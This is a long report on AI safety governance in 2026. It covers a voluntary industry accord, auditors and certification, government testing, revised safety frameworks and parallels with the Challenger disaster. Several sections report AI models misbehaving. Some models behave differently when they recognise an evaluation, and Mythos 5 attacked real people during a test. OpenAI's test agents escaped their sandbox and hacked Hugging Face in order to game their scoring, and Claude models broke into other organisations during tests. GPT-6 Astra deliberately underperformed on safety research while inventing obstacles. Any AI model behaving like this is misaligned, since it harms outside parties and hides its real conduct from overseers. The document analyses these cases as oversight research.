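Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when doing so goes against their interests. In the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already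 taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the signatories on more technical grounds, writing that they had not defined who may assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers might take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, independent review of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

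Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. That is a reason to be careful with her remedy. Accreditation might shut out a group like METR, which knows a great deal about testing models and much less about audit paperwork. But anyone can confirm the gap she describes by reading the accord.

### What the signatories have done since

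At the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise. A government task force followed, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

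The order is awkward because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor that starts in January will either wait for the standards or help write them and later judge its own work. The companies will also write their standards separately, so six auditors could end up applying six different tests. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

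The wording on boards is even softer. The companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the dates had passed by early December, so it was too early to tell whether the signatories would meet them, but having dates makes compliance easier to check, as the Seoul deadline showed.

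Some signatories have taken steps beyond those in the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also withhold new frontier models from general release until it had improved its misuse filters, and wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing, so that decision can't be credited to the accord. The accord's influence on Anthropic's decision is hard to judge, since Amodei had been calling for a slower pace for months.

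### Resignations, leaks, letters, rankings and recruitment

When a company breaks a promise without breaking a law, it is mainly employees and others whose labour or good opinion it needs who can punish it. Their efforts have had mixed success. Many of the best-documented cases concern OpenAI, whose staff have argued in public more than those at most other AI companies.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the alignment of very capable AI. Fortune later reported that the team never received anything close to that. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Within two weeks of his resignation it set up a safety committee on its board, and in September it made the committee independent of management, with authority to delay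 a release. The resignation probably contributed to these changes in how the company supervised safety.

A leak the same month brought faster change. Vox published details of exit agreements under which departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. OpenAI could not defend the practice once it became public, and ending it did not delay any product.

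Warnings that would have slowed a product fared worse. In September 2026 The New York Times reported, from internal emails, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Duball, the emails show that executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The leak became public only after the intrusion, so it could embarrass the company but not prevent the incident. OpenAI's board committee had existed for about two years by then, which suggests that the accord's fourth layer is not enough alone.

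In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians tried to enforce the Seoul commitments with an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking them. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety details only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text calls for transparency but doesn't require a report on the day of release, so the company could keep to its own interpretation.

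Another letter that spring had more effect, but it was addressed to people with legal power. OpenAI planned to remove its business from the control of the non-profit that had founded it. Former employees, academics and others urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan, to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. The owners of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had likewise resisted their peers until the NRC stepped in.

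Employees have more power than any letter-writer when nearly all of them act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, accusing him of not being candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. No frontier developer has faced a threat on that scale over a safety commitment. Employees who hold shares have a reason to hesitate, because they lose money if their company falls behind.

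Rankings can change what companies disclose, at least for a while. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere scored ten AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency, and the average score was 37. They then invited developers to submit information before the next round. By May 2024 the average had reached 58, and companies had disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each. By December 2025 the average had fallen back to about 40, partly because the researchers had made some indicators stricter and the set of companies had changed. The earlier rise may also slightly overstate the companies' improvement, because filling in a form for a ranking takes much less effort than changing how a model is trained.

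In a field with so few experts, difficulty recruiting ought to be a strong sanction against companies that break their safety commitments. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and the investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. The figure doesn't measure their motives, which could include pay, interesting work or a rising share price. There is no clear case of a frontier developer changing its safety policy because it couldn't hire. In the summer of 2025 Meta, which later got a D in the AI Safety Index, attracted prominent researchers from its rivals with extraordinary pay. If safety-minded staff follow Bengio's call to leave the frontier companies, the sanction could weaken, since those who stay would be the least likely to object.

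### Voluntary testing by the US government

Government testers can see things that parliamentarians and ranking organisations can't, if a company gives them access. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI safety institute test models before release. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration reached broader agreements that let officials review models at a stage companies had previously controlled almost alone. Officials do not block releases, but the reviews could affect how and when a model reaches the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

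The government formalised its approach after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April. An executive order in June led to a "voluntary framework" for developers of "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available today. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

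That decision caused a dispute. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the largest companies met officials that week to try to end the confusion over how the government would treat frontier models, while smaller developers complained that the rulebook was private. A small company that can't read the framework doesn't know whether its next model will be covered, how long a review might take or what a bad result would mean. Larger companies can at least ask officials these questions in meetings.

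There is a reasonable case for keeping the government's exact tests for hacking or weapons skills secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers might learn from them what to try. Those reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework, such as the definition of a covered model, the timetable, the protection of company secrets and the procedure when testers find something alarming. Medicines regulators publish their procedures and still protect manufacturers' confidential data.

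Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government and the companies from checking whether a framework has been followed. Wang and colleagues could criticise companies in 2025 because they could read the White House commitments. If a developer withheld its best model from testing, or released one over the testers' objections, the public might never learn that it had departed from the framework.

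It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The export controls on Anthropic's models came in the same month as the executive order. A company deciding whether to submit its next model must consider that refusing could bring similar treatment, though it cannot work out how likely or how damaging that would be. This risk may persuade developers to cooperate, but officials also gain a good deal of discretion over which companies suffer.

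Microsoft, which stayed out of the accord, wants to replace the voluntary arrangement. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that the most advanced models should have to go through government testing before release, under rules set in law, and that company evaluations and independent assessors should support that testing, not replace it. Microsoft has a stake in the outcome, because a legal duty would make its rivals wait for the testers too. Large companies can also afford testing more easily than small ones, so a mandatory scheme would answer the smaller developers' complaint only if the government published the rules.

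## How safety practice and AI development change each other

Safety tests are designed for the abilities their designers had in mind, and the next model usually has new ones. Testers would therefore have to keep rewriting the tests even if the law required every frontier model to pass government tests, as Microsoft proposes. Practitioners change their methods to catch up, and their findings sometimes change what companies build or how fast they build it.

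### How a test goes out of date

The cycle begins when a model gains an ability that makes an existing test unreliable. Practitioners improvise a fix, colleagues elsewhere copy it, and companies write it into their procedures. Then a later model becomes too capable for the written procedure to work.

Evaluators have been through this cycle more than once with models that recognise tests. They place a model in a tempting situation, such as a job that it could finish faster by cheating, to learn how it behaves. A good result means little if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. In 2025 evaluators began to count how often models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, wrote this in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one set of automated tests.

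It was easy to count how often a model wrote that it was being tested, and several developers began to report the results. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic's researchers identified the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppressed it and repeated the tests. Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in some of these runs.

By November 2026 Anthropic regularly used readings of a model's internal activity to score transcripts for signs that recognising a test had shaped the model's choices. The score was high in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. A LessWrong user, cheema (2026), objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour.

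The objection matters because readers need that information to interpret every other result. Suppose a model misbehaved in 3 per cent of test runs, but recognised the test in 43 per cent of runs, and this prevented all misbehaviour in those runs. The rate in the remaining runs was then 3 / 0.57, or about 5.3 per cent.

A model can also behave worse when it concludes that its situation is a test. During a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators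 to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

The institute had warned in May that such changes would make AI systems harder to oversee. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This figure is much higher than Anthropic's 43 per cent partly because it uses a weaker criterion, which a model can meet without acting differently.

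### When safety judgement slows development

Safety practice also influences AI development, as in Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced in November 2026. The company postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January so that it could first improve alignment and security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the decision.

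A commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the training schedule. Another commenter thought a sham pause would tempt someone inside the company to expose it.

A real delay may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

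The company's other measure, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, could do more because it would repeatedly interrupt the process by which each model helps to build the next. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the research automation by about two months and the white-collar automation by about three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

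The forecasts also leave out what Anthropic's staff do with the time. Six weeks of work on security could be worth more than three days of delay, especially if it stops someone from stealing the model.

Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, so his account needs confirmation from the companies that supposedly changed.

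Delaying a model's internal use is also rarer than delaying its release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability. The same article described an Anthropic model that the company had no plans to release but was using heavily for coding and generating data. Keeping a model inside the company prevents the public from misusing it but still exposes the company's staff and systems to it.

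### How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Companies have revised their safety frameworks repeatedly since the first ones appeared in 2023, often as their models came close to a threshold.

| Company and date | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Repeat the main tests every three months | Repeat them every six months | Rushed tests draw out too little of a model's ability |
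| OpenAI, April 2025 | Deploy only models whose risk after safeguards is "medium" or below | Deploy a "High" capability model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Two clear levels, each tied to specific duties |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for what rivals do | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival's release would already have changed the risk |
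| Anthropic, May 2025 | Guard model weights against theft by outsiders and most insiders | Leave out "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to systems that process the weights | Anthropic called the change minor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation | A threshold for models that could greatly change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Its research on how AI can manipulate people |
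| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safety measures fall behind the models | Separate what Anthropic will do alone from what the whole industry should do | If careful developers pause alone, less careful ones set the pace |

AI companies don't all change their safety frameworks in the same direction. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation, a closely related risk.

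Some of this looks like learning. The people who drafted the first frameworks had never tested a model near the thresholds they set, so they had to guess which tests would work. Some of those tests later stopped being informative. By February 2026 Anthropic's models were too capable for most of its automated tests of whether AI could do an entry-level researcher's job, and the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff. When a test stops working, the company has to change any rule that depends on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to the thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

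The main argument for calling it a retreat is the timing. A company sets a threshold before it knows how difficult compliance will be, and the promise is valuable because it should still hold once the company finds out. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model the rule covered, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company would have met the earlier version.

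Competition is also grounds for suspicion, since two of the stated reasons in the table concern what other developers might do. If several companies are allowed to relax their rules whenever a rival does, each relaxation can justify another. OpenAI tried to limit this by promising to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those promises would slow a decline in safeguards but not prevent it.

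The change to the testing interval is the most convincing example of learning, because testers underestimate models when they are rushed. The change to the rule on insiders is much harder to defend. Anthropic could have avoided most of the suspicion by applying the looser rule only to models it had not yet begun to test.

The wording of a company's framework also doesn't fully predict what the company will do. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it delayed a training run even though no rule required it to.

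### Challenger and normalization of deviance

A company can also relax its standards without anyone deciding to. In normalization of deviance, breaches of a safety norm gradually come to seem normal because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, judged that the safety margin was wide enough and approved more flights. The erosion recurred on later flights, and they gradually began to treat it as an acceptable risk.

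On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal in the cold. NASA officials disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

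Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind disasters of this kind:

- **Production pressure.** The launch had already slipped several times. Engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe, when NASA should have had to establish that it was safe.
- **False assurance from prior success.** The shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal accident. But if one launch in ten were fatal, a run of 24 safe ones would still happen about 8 per cent of the time (0.9²⁴).
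- **Structural secrecy.** Layers of management and division of labour can keep a warning from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. NASA's most senior launch officials didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** NASA's safety engineers reported to the same management that was under pressure to launch.

The team in the invented case could drift in the same way. It releases a model despite two unexplained runs, and nothing bad happens. When the next model switches off its monitoring in five runs, somebody remembers that two were acceptable last time. By the third model, the behaviour has a name and a standard paragraph in the release documents, and the team no longer spends two days investigating it.

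Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in AI companies. Frontier developers race one another, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety staff from the people who decide on releases, and largely write and apply their own rules. Outside checks also appear to be optional. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. But the institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, so one missed model doesn't establish a trend.

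A serious weakness of the comparison is that all three of its historical cases ended badly. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes for their unusually full records, and they accept that such cases can't show how often the four mechanisms lead to disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 out of 100 organisations suffer a disaster, and that all 3 had the four mechanisms. If 90 of the 100 had them, the risk for an organisation with the mechanisms would be 3 in 90, hardly more than average, but if only 6 had them, it would be 3 in 6.

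Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered. They take this as support for their argument, but it may mean that the process is common and usually ends without catastrophe. A better study would compare organisations under similar pressure that did and did not have disasters. A similar selection problem hid a link between temperature and damage on the eve of the Challenger launch, when the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. When the presidential commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 17°C or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

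NASA's later history weakens the reassuring argument that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA was. After Challenger, the agency flew 87 missions without losing a crew, but it also grew used to pieces of insulating foam striking the shuttle, until one strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. NASA knew the Challenger story better than any other organisation did, so knowing about the danger is evidently not enough to prevent another accident.

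Barkett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require waiting for a disaster. If companies are learning, changes to their frameworks should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events and grow more permissive. The revisions in the table are mixed. Anthropic's testing interval and Google DeepMind's new threshold are consistent with learning, while OpenAI's exception for rivals responds to competition.

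The test can't always separate the two, because a rival's release of a dangerous model is both a competitive event and new information about safety. The test could also misclassify a deliberate choice as drift. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its promise to pause, and gave its reasons. Even if those reasons were bad, arguing openly about the rule shows that people were still aware of it.

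Several of the proposed remedies would be useful even if the analogy is only partly right. Barkett and colleagues want companies to produce fresh evidence of safety for each new model, answer staff objections in writing, and give the power to halt a release to people whose managers are not under pressure to ship. Kroll and colleagues would also reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what might go wrong.

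### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but the company did not yet know whose it was. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to identify their own agents as the source, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility.

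*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and John Schulman, one of its co-founders, both asked OpenAI for more details, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, posted a 13-point list of matters to investigate. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that OpenAI's statement was publicity first and an admission of fault second.

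OpenAI brought in Greenblatt and two METR staff, who worked on site for six days. Their report, METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. OpenAI had first announced that the agents broke in to get the answers to their test, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could game it.

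The most useful response to OpenAI's disclosure may have come from a competitor, Anthropic, which searched its own records although no rule required it to. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the search. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins by the company's models and urged other developers to run similar searches.

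OpenAI had missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of the earlier observations, and testing resumed once staff had repaired the service. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. According to the company, the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

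This closely fits structural secrecy, because one part of the company had information that another part needed. It is weaker evidence of normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers examined O-ring damage for more than four years and repeatedly judged it acceptable. OpenAI's warning signs lasted about two months, and OpenAI does not describe anyone deciding that the agents' behaviour was acceptable.

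Within weeks, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay.

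OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold in late August. Anthropic suspended some training and tests and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could go back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the suspended training has since resumed.

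Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter from employees, which both companies had endorsed. The incidents are a more likely cause, since both companies linked the pauses to them, though the letter may have made it easier to pause.

The UK AI Security Institute, whose own test had gone wrong, suspended its riskiest hacking evaluations. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the institute had turned this improvised response into written guidance for other testers, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

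### When AI does part of the safety work

AI systems did much of the searching after these incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those would have needed about 77 working years.

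Claude found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a reviewer that misses half of all such cases would still catch all four about 6 per cent of the time. Human spot checks can't rule out many missed cases either. If people reread 3,000 transcripts that Claude had cleared and found nothing, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared transcripts contained a missed case. Among 9.2 million transcripts, there could still be about 9,000 missed cases. Staff would learn more by planting a few hundred invented break-ins and counting how many Claude found, although they could plant only the kinds they had thought of.

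Professional norms don't work well for AI reviewers. Human evaluators are careful partly because colleagues will remember if they are not, and an AI reviewer has no career to protect. A staff member therefore has to answer for its conclusions and have enough time to question them. Independence is also a problem. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. Claude may well catch mistakes, but Anthropic trained it, and the assessment covers models from the same family.

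Training for newcomers is likely to suffer as well. They have learned the work partly by reading transcripts and marking the odd ones, which AI can now do faster. A team that gives all of this work to AI will save money for a few years and then have fewer people who can tell when the AI is wrong. The team could instead have newcomers read some transcripts first and then compare their notes with the AI's.

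A harder problem is that an AI system may do safety work badly on purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they were described as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

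The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research does look bad out of context. For example, researchers may train a model to evade monitors in order to improve the monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Colleagues would expect a human researcher with such doubts to raise them, and would stop trusting one who only pretended to try. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

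People have objected to similar concealment by a company. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that in June 2026 Anthropic abandoned a policy of covertly limiting the model's usefulness for AI research, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Users who don't know about a limit may blame their own idea for a poor result and drop a promising line of research, when they could have switched to another tool.

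If the gap in OpenAI's experiment carried over to everyday work, a company that relied on such a model would get more than a third less help from it on safety work than on capabilities work, and safety practice would fall further behind the models it is meant to check. Evaluators can look for such a gap by giving a model the same task under two descriptions, as OpenAI did. This works only if the model doesn't detect the comparison, because a model that did could underperform equally on both versions, and the evaluators would see no gap.

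## Certifying people, companies and AI systems

Certification needs requirements that stay the same long enough for someone to write them down, train assessors and examine applicants. AI evaluators have replaced several of their methods since 2023. Several organisations nevertheless sell AI certificates to auditors, companies that build or use AI, and makers of AI agents.

### From a standard to a certificate

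The steps are easiest to follow in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. KPMG (2025) describes such a system as a set of policies, processes and controls that govern how an organisation designs, develops, deploys and uses AI. Experts from national standards bodies negotiated the text, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. To comply, a company has to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why they don't apply. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for models, because the same text has to suit a hospital, a bank and a frontier developer.

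An accreditor then checks the firms that want to issue certificates. In Britain, UKAS does this against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. Its assessors watch a firm's auditors at work, and in September 2025 they were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. At that point seven firms, including BSI and Schellman, were close to accreditation, and 12 more had applied. By March 2026 BSI held accreditation from British, Dutch and American bodies. The certifier DQS says its American accreditation confirms competence, impartiality and consistent auditing.

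ISO (2025) published its AI-specific rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, nineteen months after the AI management standard itself, ISO/IEC 42001. In the meantime, accreditors could apply the general standard for certifiers, but no international text specified what an auditor of AI management had to know. Tesseract Academy's *ISO 42001 assurance gap* therefore goes too far when it describes the certificates from those months as having "no scheme behind them".

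The certifier normally examines a company in two stages. Auditors first read the company's policies, risk assessments and list of chosen controls to see whether it is ready. Then they interview staff and sample records. The auditors trace model releases back to approvals, test results and sign-offs, according to AI CERTs, a training company. If nobody approved a release that needed approval, they report a nonconformity. The company has to deal with any serious nonconformities before it gets a certificate.

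The certificate covers only a stated scope, which the company proposes. A company can have its customer-service product certified and leave out its research laboratory, so a buyer can't tell from the logo alone what was certified. The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns every year for a shorter audit, reassesses the whole system before renewal, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate at any time during the three years.

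Companies choose and pay their certifiers, so a lenient certifier may win more clients. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a British government team, warned that this "race to the bottom" can also destroy trust in certificates that deserve it. The unit suggested removing certifiers that perform badly, which requires identifying them. Tesseract Academy reports that users of the main international database can't list certificates by certifier, so outsiders would struggle to notice if one certifier's clients kept getting into trouble.

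### What the certificates attest

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers one of the best-known personal credentials, a certificate in AI governance. Candidates take a 100-question multiple-choice exam on how AI works, which laws apply to it and how to manage its risks. In 2025 the exam cost non-members $799. Holders renew every two years by paying a fee and completing 20 hours of further education. The certificate is evidence that the holder knew enough to pass the exam when they took it, but earning it requires no auditing experience.

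In 2025 ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched a narrower credential in AI auditing. Only people with a recognised audit qualification can apply, so it is better evidence of experience. But that experience may be in checking payroll systems, which is poor preparation for reading a model's transcripts. BABL AI and ForHumanity also certify AI auditors, using their own training programmes. An organisation that sells both the course and the certificate has some reason to pass its students.

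ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are still rare. NovelVista, which sells training, cites an unofficial industry estimate of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. The true number is probably higher, because such compilations miss companies that never announced their certificates. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), which included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, counted 1,611,729 valid certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, at the end of 2025. Consultants mostly estimate that ISO/IEC 42001 certification, including preparation, costs even a small company tens of thousands of dollars.

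Certified companies can still have serious accidents. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* records that Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing the risks of its tests without trying to get out of the test environment. The scope Anthropic chose for its certificate may not have covered the tests in which this happened.

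The standard's critics also complain that it rewards minimal effort as much as serious effort. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". The auditor also does not have to establish that the company's product works, so a company could keep excellent records while building a hospital tool that gave beds to healthier patients ahead of sicker ones. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collected 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had caused harm, and argued that policymakers too often assume that AI systems work.

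AIUC-1 is a standard for certifying AI agents, such as one that answers customers' calls and can issue refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also sells insurance against the damage agents do, introduced it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the developer's safeguards, and testers attack the agent, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a message. A certificate lasts a year, but the developer must have the agent retested at least every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was among the first to obtain a certificate and got an insurance policy with it.

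This is much closer to the product, but a round of tests can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent issues a wrongful refund in one conversation out of 10,000, a round of 5,000 test conversations has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such refund (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). At that rate, an agent handling 100,000 real conversations a month would make the mistake about ten times a month.

The link to insurance gives the company behind AIUC-1 a reason to choose requirements that predict losses, at least if it bears some of those losses itself. The company also needs customers, and a standard that few agents could pass would attract few of them.

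| Certificate | What it attests | What it leaves open | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IAPP's AI governance certificate** | The holder passed a written exam | Whether the holder can judge a real system | Two years |
| **ISACA's AI audit credential** | A qualified auditor passed a further exam on AI | Whether the auditor can test a frontier model | As long as the holder keeps up further education |
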